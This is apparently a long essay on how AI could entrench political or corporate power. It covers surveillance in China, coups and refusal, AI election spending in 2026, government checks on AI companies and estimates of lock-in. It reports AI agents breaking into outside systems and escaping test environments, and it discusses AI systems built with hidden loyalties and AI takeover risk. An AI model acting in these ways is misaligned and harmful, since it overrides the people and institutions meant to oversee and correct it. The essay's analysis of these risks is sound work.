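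Finally, a few people could have much better AI than everyone else, which would make them harder to keep in check. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous ones. Executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted access on security grounds. They might not even need robots, because governments have many legal powers that they seldom use for lack of staff. With enough AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns examined in detail and leave supporters alone.

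The three dangers reinforce one another, since a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to create hidden loyalties that nobody else could detect. An openly loyal army is the easiest of the three to imagine, because each step towards it could look like normal military practice, whereas a hidden loyalty would have to go unnoticed by employees, auditors and rival companies for years.

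### Evidence from China

The earliest direct measurement of the loop between AI and political power comes from facial recognition in China. Beraja and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and makers of facial-recognition AI. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

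Beraja and colleagues measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity typically varies. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to it. When they counted only the unrest they could predict from the weather and from protests elsewhere on the same day, Beraja and colleagues found a larger increase, of between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

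The AI also seemed to reduce protest. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the weather had about half as much effect, though cameras without AI made no clear difference. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise. In one version of the calculation, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

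Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the AI technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This result bears most directly on refusal, because patrol officers are the ones who face crowds. The effect is modest, because departments still needed officers, including people to interpret the AI's output.

On the innovation side of the loop, Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other firms produced less software when the police's suppliers produced more. The extra software was therefore probably a net gain for the industry.

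A larger study has since reached similar conclusions about protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used 8.2 million street-level photographs to map China's cameras and compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The likely explanation is that facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. But the citywide result is only a correlation, and cities that buy more facial recognition may also differ in other ways. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, they reduced protest within about 200 metres, but some protests may have moved a few streets away.

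Even so, people in China still protest over unpaid wages and seized land. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a growing number of incidents while digital control has deepened. This does not contradict the other studies, because there might have been even more protest without the AI. But it shows that the world's best-equipped surveillance state is far from total control.

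AI may make more difference to governments that are just starting to build a system of control. China's surveillance relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations built up over decades. Carrozza and colleagues argue that other governments can now buy a substitute for part of this network, and that a later government would find it hard to remove once it is connected to national identity records. The same technology also attracts elected governments. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance under any kind of government.

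### The autocrat's information problem

Officials tend to hide their failures from a ruler they fear, and citizens pretend to be loyal, so the ruler may not see trouble coming. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI hides this problem without solving it. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned angry depositors' Covid health codes red so that they couldn't travel to protest. Anyone who relied on the data would have seen a health risk instead of a local cover-up.

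They also argue that a system for predicting dissent will always make harmful mistakes, because dissidents are rare. Suppose that ten people in a population of a million are real threats, and that a system judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore most of the alarms, in which case the system is of little use, or act on them and make thousands of new enemies. If they make the system less sensitive, it will miss more of the real threats.

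Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because a government could check each suspect again:

| Checks, each 99% accurate | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 |

Human investigators could not look closely at 10,000 people, but cheap AI investigators might be able to. The table assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same misleading messages, the second and third will add little. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, by using code words or leaving their phones at home. Rulers will therefore probably still face the trade-off, though AI could make it much less severe.

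Von Knebel goes further and suggests that AI could solve the problem. Democracies have had an advantage over autocracies partly because they process information better, and AI could remove that advantage. For example, a ruler might have AI compare officials' reports with satellite images, bank transfers and hospital records. An AI system has no career to protect, so it would have less reason than an official to hide bad news, unless its makers had trained it to please.

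AI will probably help rulers detect false statistics more than false loyalty. If a governor invents a factory, satellite images will show no lorries there, but a citizen who praises the government in every message may leave no record of what they really think. The thresholds in Kuran's model would therefore remain hard to measure.

Censorship could also make an autocrat's AI less useful. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers must leave out any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is "illegal or undesirable". A model trained this way may know little about what the government's critics believe. The leadership could commission an uncensored model for its own use, but it would have to trust the people who built it and could read its answers.

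### Engineers and opponents

A ruler who replaced half a million soldiers with machines would depend instead on engineers to maintain them, and any of those engineers might sabotage the system or help a rival. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay well and watch closely than an army, but they are harder to replace. Their employers may refuse too, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Department of War.

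This check could be short-lived, because AI already does a growing share of AI research. Once AI can maintain and improve itself, a ruler might not need anyone with technical skill. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that AI companies keep separate human teams in charge of different stages of development, even when the work no longer requires people.

The ruler's opponents will have AI as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to have the advantage at first, and citizens to catch up as they learn how the systems fail and get better tools. Since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, an opposition party or newspaper could use them to search public records for signs of a plot or to organise a strike. They would be much less help against an armed robot, and a government that controlled the data centres and networks could cut off access for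 most of its opponents. AI is therefore most useful to opponents before anyone has seized power.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By late 2026, governments had automated surveillance much further than the use of force. China is the best-documented case. According to Ryan and colleagues, AI does much of the online censorship there and can delete banned material within seconds. But they reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still needed people for political and cultural judgment. The researchers expect that need to shrink.

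China's courts are moving in the same direction. The AI Justice Atlas reports that the country's highest court wanted every court to use AI tools by the end of 2025 and AI to be fully part of the judicial process by 2030. Some of these tools recommend judgments and sentences. Judges who must explain why they departed from a tool's recommendation could find it harder to refuse a political prosecution, even though a person still signs the verdict.

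| Work | What AI did in China | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Found and deleted much of the banned material | Reviewers who judged unclear cases |
| Policing | Identified faces and predicted who might cause trouble | Officers who made arrests |
| Courts | Drafted documents and recommended some sentences | Judges and prosecutors |

Force is much less automated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the military AI systems of 2025 as only following instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. There is no public evidence that any government has since replaced a large part of its army or riot police with autonomous machines. Iran's rulers had AI street cameras in January 2026, but they still needed armed men to stay in power. This evidence suggests that entrenched power could still end because people refused to follow orders.

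Soldiers' ability to refuse orders could stop being a check on rulers long before an army is fully automated. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. A small automated force might also be enough to carry out a coup, if it could defeat or deter the human units around it.

Even a few machines could also prevent a mutiny from spreading. Suppose an army has ten battalions. The first will refuse to fire on a crowd whatever the others do, the second will refuse once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, so all ten end up refusing. If the ruler replaces the fourth battalion with machines that always obey, the first three still refuse, but the fifth will refuse only after four others have, so the mutiny stops at three. If the ruler instead chooses which battalions to replace at random, an average of 4.5 will refuse when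 one is replaced, and fewer than two when three are.

A real army would be less fragile than this chain, because several units might be ready to refuse at the same point. But the example shows why the share of soldiers a government has replaced is a poor measure of how much of the check remains.

Keeping power takes more than seizing it. Kapp held Berlin but could not get the ministries to work. People could still weaken a ruler's hold on power by refusing to cooperate until the ruler could defeat any unit that changed sides, keep the state and economy running through a general strike, and repair the AI, all without people who might refuse. The ruler's allies would need to act before then. But like the allies of Svolik's established autocrats, generals might accept each new batch of machines until they no longer commanded enough people to object.

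### Building refusal into AI

If machines are going to do the work of soldiers and officials, developers could build them to refuse some orders. Anthropic has tried to do this with Claude. In its constitution for the model, Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

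Anthropic absolutely forbids Claude to help any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. This rule covers only flagrant cases. In other cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude becomes convinced that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should take this as a strong sign that somebody has manipulated it.

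AI refusal could be much stronger or much weaker than human refusal. Soldiers differ, so a ruler can usually find some who will obey and some who will not. Copies of one model tend to behave alike. If the model reliably refuses, the ruler cannot find a willing copy by asking a million of them. But an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others, so an army of a million robots might be no harder to persuade than a single soldier. Whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that companies keep versions of their models with few safeguards for their own staff to use.

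It is also unclear who should decide what a model refuses. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that society normally reserves this kind of conscientious objection for people with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to write a "constitution". According to *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, Anthropic has left it extremely unclear what Claude should do if the people in charge of it are illegitimate, as they would be after a coup.

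Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems should follow the law and refuse orders to break it. This would give the company less discretion, but the law is often uncertain, especially in a constitutional crisis. They consider three ways for an AI system to interpret it:

- The system could follow what the authors of the rules intended, but then the authors could have intentions that nobody else knows about.
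- It could follow the rulings of a court or committee, but then the court could use it to take power.
- It could interpret the text itself, but then a clever lawyer might find a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

They do not choose between these. Their firmest advice is to test the systems on a vast number of strange and controversial cases before anyone arms them.

Following the law would also have been wrong in some of the most important cases of refusal. The soldiers who stopped firing on crowds in Romania in 1989 were disobeying their government, and a machine that strictly followed Romanian law might have kept firing. China's AI rules already require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid it to encourage subversion of the state. Law-abiding AI would therefore protect a democracy against a coup but could make an existing dictatorship harder to remove. Anthropic avoids part of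 this problem by telling Claude that its support for checks on power need not depend on what the law requires, but this leaves more to the judgment of the model and the company.

Other safeguards divide control so that less depends on any one system's judgment. Each officer might command only a small group of machines, or a large group might need several officials' approval to move, with a court able to veto the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest a separate off-switch under human control, and perhaps a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

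They also want armies to buy AI from several independent developers, but this helps only if no single developer's machines could win alone. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. With one developer, the risk of a coup is 10%. With three, the risk rises to 27% if any one developer's machines could carry out a coup alone. If a coup requires machines from at least two developers working together, the risk falls to about 3%. The other developers' systems must therefore be able to intervene against a coup, and must actually do so.

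The same reasoning applies to access to AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies share AI that is good at political strategy as widely as possible. Where that is too dangerous, legislators from all the major parties, auditors and many of the company's employees should have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Military AI should not be shared widely, but several government bodies should oversee its development. Every additional user makes it more likely that a terrorist group or foreign government will obtain the system. A single national AI project might be more secure, but it could leave nobody outside the project with AI good enough to check it.

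A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still expect them to help, because a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The safeguards would do little against a ruler who already controlled the legislature, courts and the companies that supplied the AI.

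## Whether governments and voters can still check AI companies

Elections, courts and legislatures can restrain an AI company only as long as the company does not control them. The best place to test this is the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. If these companies could use their money to control Congress, they could write the laws meant to restrain them. In 2026 some of their owners and investors spent heavily on elections, with poor results. The companies did better dealing directly with the White House.

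### Leading the Future

A super PAC is an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The best-known one in AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. NOTUS (2026) reports that the group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

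*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the AI industry's method of influencing elections to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, Fairshake took credit. Other politicians then had a reason to avoid offending the cryptocurrency industry, even if it never spent money against them.

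The threat of campaign spending works best at deterring the first few legislators to speak up, much as the police in Kuran's model only have to arrest the first protester. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one candidate in 2026, so $100 million would pay for roughly 12 campaigns of that size. If only a dozen legislators proposed a strict AI law, the group could target all of them, but if a bare majority of both houses (269 people) voted for it, each would have less than a 5% chance of being a target.

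Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that three Republicans backed by Leading the Future won their primaries in March, all in safe seats. Two weeks later, candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency money mostly lost in Illinois, Brown (2026) reported for the Associated Press. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries.

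A high win rate doesn't show that a group's money won the seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners may still earn their gratitude.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has large donations from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

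By October the group was in trouble. It had received no new donations in the previous quarter and had just over $20 million left. Conway reportedly regretted giving it money, and Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The group was even supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin blame its troubles on a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, after which voters wanted regulation even more.

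New groups were also spending against the industry. Guardrails Alliance had money from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans over AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists how each side did in November:

| Group | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | Lost three competitive races; most of its wins were in safe seats |
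| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Four named Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Defeat candidates close to the industry | All ten people they opposed lost |

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and voted against the industry on 40 of them.

### What one election can show

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so the effect of AI money is hard to separate from the effect of party. Public First's results suggest that party mattered more, since the same network did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans. If each had the same 80% chance of losing as Public First's Republicans, all three would lose about half the time even if the money made no difference. Their defeats are therefore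 weak evidence that support from the AI industry hurts a candidate.

Commentators also disagree about how much AI influenced voters. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI for the Democrats' victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll doesn't settle the question, because people can call an issue important and still vote for the party they would have chosen without it.

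The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, since people voted directly on data centres. But people may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on how a company tests its models. Campaign advertisements are even weaker evidence of voters' opinions on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that these groups paid for one advertisement praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

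The election shows that a rich industry cannot reliably buy a prominent seat when the public is against it. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in 2026, and Brown won. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, spent nearly half a billion dollars during the campaign and got almost nothing for it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). These defeats could also weaken the super PACs' influence in Congress, since White argues that much of it came from fear of them.

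But AI money was also on the winning side. By Gage's count, groups that wanted more regulation or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million, while groups that wanted less regulation spent $27.9 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, though Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Anthropic may be right about regulation, but a company that helps elect its own regulators still gains political power. Competition between AI companies limited what either side could achieve with its money, but no opponent has comparable money to spend on issues where the companies agree.

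The sums were also tiny compared with what the companies could afford. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, about 0.004% of the $2 trillion at which Anthropic hoped the stock market would value it. An election in which the industry spent a hundred times as much, or in which AI systems ran thousands of personalised campaigns, could turn out differently. Elections are also only one channel of influence. AI companies and their executives donate directly to politicians, and White's newsletter, Citation Needed, tracks these donations, including $108,887 to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson.

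### Agreements without enforcement

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House and agreed to safety commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, assign staff to prevent the models from hacking other systems, and hire outside auditors. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement, and no public authority receives the audits.

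Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the auditors would report to an independent committee, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this meant each company's board. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who would read its audits.

The agreement could still be useful. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law, and Zuckerberg called it a start. An audit might also give courts or legislators evidence they would otherwise lack. But a voluntary agreement can delay a binding one. Trump opposed federal legislation at the time, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already planning their own standards body, which would help decide how companies report incidents.

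Reporting matters because a government can't punish an intrusion it doesn't know about. For example, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system two months earlier. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

Anthropic has asked for binding laws, but it has also tried to shape them. The day before the White House meeting, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, brought the leader of the Senate suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. In October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. The Next Web explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that under the draft, the government could stop a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This would be hard to prove, since the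 company would have most of the evidence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Publicity therefore worked as a check, though only because somebody leaked the draft. Amodei has since published an essay arguing for what a law should contain, and *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the essay as a five-part plan.

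### Who controls the companies

Shareholders can normally replace a company's directors, but founders often arrange to keep control when they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's plan for its stock market listing gives 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes to a single share, which its seven co-founders will hold through a separate company. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, sees this as part of a wider pattern in which investors fund AI without getting a say in it. Meta, for example, announced plans to sell up to $60 billion of new shares with no votes.

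With 50.1% of the votes, the seven founders would win any ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposed them, which is a form of entrenchment. If they decided among themselves by majority, four of them could determine the result.

Founder control can protect a company's principles from investors who want quick profits. A company that refuses a valuable government contract on ethical grounds may need owners who can ignore the share price. But founder control would also protect founders who abandoned those principles, and the same protection would pass to whoever controlled the special share after them.

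Employees may be a stronger check than shareholders for now. Brockman gave way to OpenAI's staff because the company needed them, not because they had votes. If AI takes over most of their work, they will lose this influence, just as soldiers would if obedient machines replaced them.

### What governments can still do to a company

The clearest test of a government's power over an AI company began in February 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human control. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

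The president could thus cut a leading AI company off from the world's largest government without a new law, but he could not make Anthropic give in. A court restored the agencies' use of Claude, and by the autumn the company was planning one of the largest stock market listings in history. In October the Justice Department appealed the ruling. Linford reports that on the same day the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked Anthropic's executives to testify in an investigation. The timing doesn't prove the two were connected, but a government has many ways to put pressure on a company.

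American states have acted without waiting for Congress. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms children. In November, California sued the company over a July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state blames inadequate safeguards. A court can award damages or order a company to change its practices, and a company can't escape a state lawsuit by persuading the president. But lawsuits usually come after the harm.

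The European Union can act earlier. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December, because their agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, so the first cases could decide whether Europe can regulate what a company does before it releases a model.

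A fine alone might not deter a large company. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, less than 1% of the $265.6 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing. Losing access to the European market would hurt far more. But a company that kept its best model for its own research would have little to lose from a ban on selling it.

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, can also do a lot without the president's agreement. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists investigations, negotiations over spending, and the power to block nominees. But investigations depend on witnesses' cooperation. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress in late 2026, he reportedly said mostly that he did not know or could not recall.

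All this suggests that governments can still impose large costs on AI companies. It is less clear that they can find out what the companies are doing in time to prevent harm.

### When the government commands the company

Weakening a company's power does not always weaken the feedback loop, because the power may pass to the government. A government has an army, a police force and the power to make laws, which a leading AI company lacks, but it usually depends on companies for the best AI. If it could order the leading company to do whatever it wanted, it would have both the best AI and the powers of the state.

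The small model of the loop shows how much this could matter. As before, a is the capability a holder gains from power, b is the power it gains from capability, and the loop grows when ab is greater than dg. Suppose the two rates of loss, d and g, are both 0.3, so that dg is 0.09:

| Holder | a | b | ab | Does the loop grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |
| Government alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | No |
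| Government that commands the company | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company is good at turning favours into better AI but poor at turning AI into political power, and the government has the opposite strengths. They can sustain the loop together but not alone, so a merger could take a holder past the threshold without any advance in AI.

Stead and Hobbs warn that an actor could suddenly gain control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion. They call the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War a "warning shot". A complete government victory would have been a successful check on a company, but it would also have removed one of the few remaining limits on the government's use of AI. Anthropic's refusal protected Americans from surveillance only to the extent that other suppliers refused too.

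The merger could also happen by agreement. A government might protect a friendly company from lawsuits and competitors in return for surveillance tools or political advice. The fictional Apex AI gained power in roughly this way. Voters might find this harder to recognise than an open takeover, because the company would still look private.

Much depends on whether a law lets officials restrain a company or direct it. A regulator can limit what a company does by ordering tests, imposing fines or stopping a release, without gaining the use of its AI. Officials do gain the use of it if they can order the company to change its model's behaviour or to serve only the government. Even a power to approve models could be abused if the president approved only those from loyal companies. It would be safer to give that power to an independent agency, require the agency to publish its reasons and let courts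 overrule it.

Dividing the checks among several bodies also helps. California, the European Commission and a Congress controlled by the opposition party can all restrain OpenAI, but none of them commands the American army. But a company may then face conflicting rules, which is part of the industry's case for one national law.

### Whether the law can keep up

The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not enforce the law's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The United States Congress has been even slower on social media, leaving most of the regulation to judges and juries after years of debate following the 2016 election. In September 2026, Speaker Johnson said that technological change and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had made less than two years before.

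Mozilla found that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued, task length would grow about 20-fold in the two years it might take to pass a law and begin enforcing it, or 256-fold if the doubling time fell to three months. A law that named particular abilities or tests could be out of date before it took effect.

Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. During the banking crisis of March 1933, Congress took one day to pass a law giving the government sweeping powers over banks. A law can also give an agency broad powers and let it update the details. Governments can therefore act in time even though ordinary legislation is slow, but they may need a visible crisis to do so, and a gradual loss of control might not provide one.

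Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, with compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models. The Democrats would need only a few Republican votes in the Senate. The main obstacle is the president, who can veto any bill, as *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out. On Hashim's early estimate of up to 56 Democratic senators and 261 representatives, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign after a heavy midterm defeat, but this is a guess about how he would react.

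Voters cannot replace the president until November 2028, and some people in the industry expect AI research to change completely before then. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2026 that AI was more likely to become able to improve itself without human help in 2027 than in 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quoted a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to surpass people at AI research within nine months, and Patel said the company should publish its evidence. If these forecasts are right, the most important decisions may come before the 2028 election, but if they are five years too early, voters will choose a president at least once first.

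Restrictions on data centres may come faster than federal law. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. Such bans would act directly on the loop by slowing growth in the supply of computing power. But companies can build in other states or countries, and analysts still expect heavy spending on AI in 2027. A company that already has most of the chips might even benefit if its rivals could not build more data centres.

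Several developments would show that governments and voters were losing the ability to check a company:

- Politicians who support strict AI laws start to lose even when their party does well, or most of them stop proposing such laws although voters still want them.
- Companies keep their most powerful models for internal use, and no law lets an outsider inspect them.
- Regulators cannot understand a company's systems without using AI that the same company controls.
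- A company defies a court, and the government gives way because its army, tax office or hospitals cannot work without the company's AI.
- A president can direct what a leading company's models do, and courts or Congress cannot reverse the orders.

A company defying a court and getting away with it would be the most serious sign that governments can no longer check AI companies, but also one of the last to appear. Governments would come to depend on the company before that, and their dependence would be easier to measure. A government could test it by switching an important service to another supplier for a week. If the service failed, officials would know that they could no longer credibly threaten to cut the company off.

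## How likely permanent entrenchment is, and what would show it approaching

No ruler, company or AI system has held permanent power over the world, so nobody can work out the chance of it from past cases. The published estimates are judgements, and they concern different questions.

### Rule by fewer than 25 people

The most detailed estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written under the pseudonym nonplus and also published in Forethought's newsletter. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

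If there is an even chance that both assumptions hold, this contributes about 12 percentage points to overall risk. The figure leaves out an AI takeover, which Christiano put at 15% within three years, and the gradual loss of influence that could happen without anyone seizing power.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of a company are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

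The other two routes avoid that obstacle but face others. If the autocracy is China, it would have to overtake a country with about nine times its computing power, though its leaders would meet little resistance at home. A democratic leader with a friendly AI company would have the state's powers and the best AI, but would still have to deal with courts, a legislature, rival companies and the company's own staff.

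The 8% could be too low if governments come to depend on AI companies for their defence. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares the problem to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Governments will increasingly need AI to find software flaws, detect fraud and stop drones, because their opponents will be using AI too. A government might then see a company becoming too powerful but be unable to do without it. For now it could turn to another supplier, since the top few companies are within months of one another in capability.

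According to nonplus, the ranges around these figures are wide, and they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can make guesses consistent with one another, but not more accurate. Suppose a route to power has four steps, and each must succeed. The route has a 6% chance of success if each step has a 50% chance, 13% if each has 60%, and 24% if each has 70%. Few people could say whether 50% or 70% is the better guess for a step that has never happened, yet the choice changes the result fourfold. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because it rests on a reason that other people can check.

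### A large lead that rivals could still recover

*ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, describes a narrower case in which a big lead could become irreversible. A country that got far ahead in space could keep its rivals from following by using satellites to shoot down their rockets as they launch. By the newsletter's estimate, such a system might cost between $150 billion and $390 billion to set up, and the United States is already pursuing a similarly capable one for missile defence. If the leader could keep rivals out while robots built up its industry in space, it might eventually outgrow everyone on Earth.

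The researchers think there is about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that a well-resourced rival could still close, and a 5% chance that it allows complete domination. In the remaining 10%, power in space reflects power on Earth. Rivals could launch more rockets than the satellites could hit, attack the satellites, or threaten war on the ground. These estimates are judgements too, but they are a useful check on arguments that treat any large advantage as permanent. Forethought chose to study this route because it seemed the most concrete and concerning one in space, and still thought a lead that rivals could close was far more likely than complete domination.

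### What "a third less variance" means

In a paper for Forethought, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so it shrinks as the future becomes more settled. The estimate covers the whole future, including good outcomes.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and each looks equally likely today. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle which it will be, and otherwise the odds stay the same, the expected variance falls by a third. It would also fall by a third if events settled nothing but moved the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in either direction. The estimate therefore doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance of lock-in.

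A good constitution that lasted forever would reduce the variance as much as a bad one, so the estimate does not imply a one-in-three chance of disaster. MacAskill attributes most of the expected fall in variance to things other than human extinction or AI taking power from people, such as concentrated power, the settlement of space and the design of new minds. He is not confident that any of them will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to matter.

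### A simulation in which time runs out in 2027

Someone submitted a much more pessimistic estimate to the web forum LessWrong in 2026, along with a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against AI-written text, but the post's assumptions are explicit enough to check.

The simulation treats the leading AI companies as one group. Their share of power grows with their lead in capability, the value of the labour they replace, and their share of the market. Three things determine how strongly society reacts:

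- Public awareness rises with visible unemployment, after a delay of a year and a half.
- Laws follow public awareness, after another two and a half years.
- Lobbying weakens the laws, and grows as the companies become more powerful.

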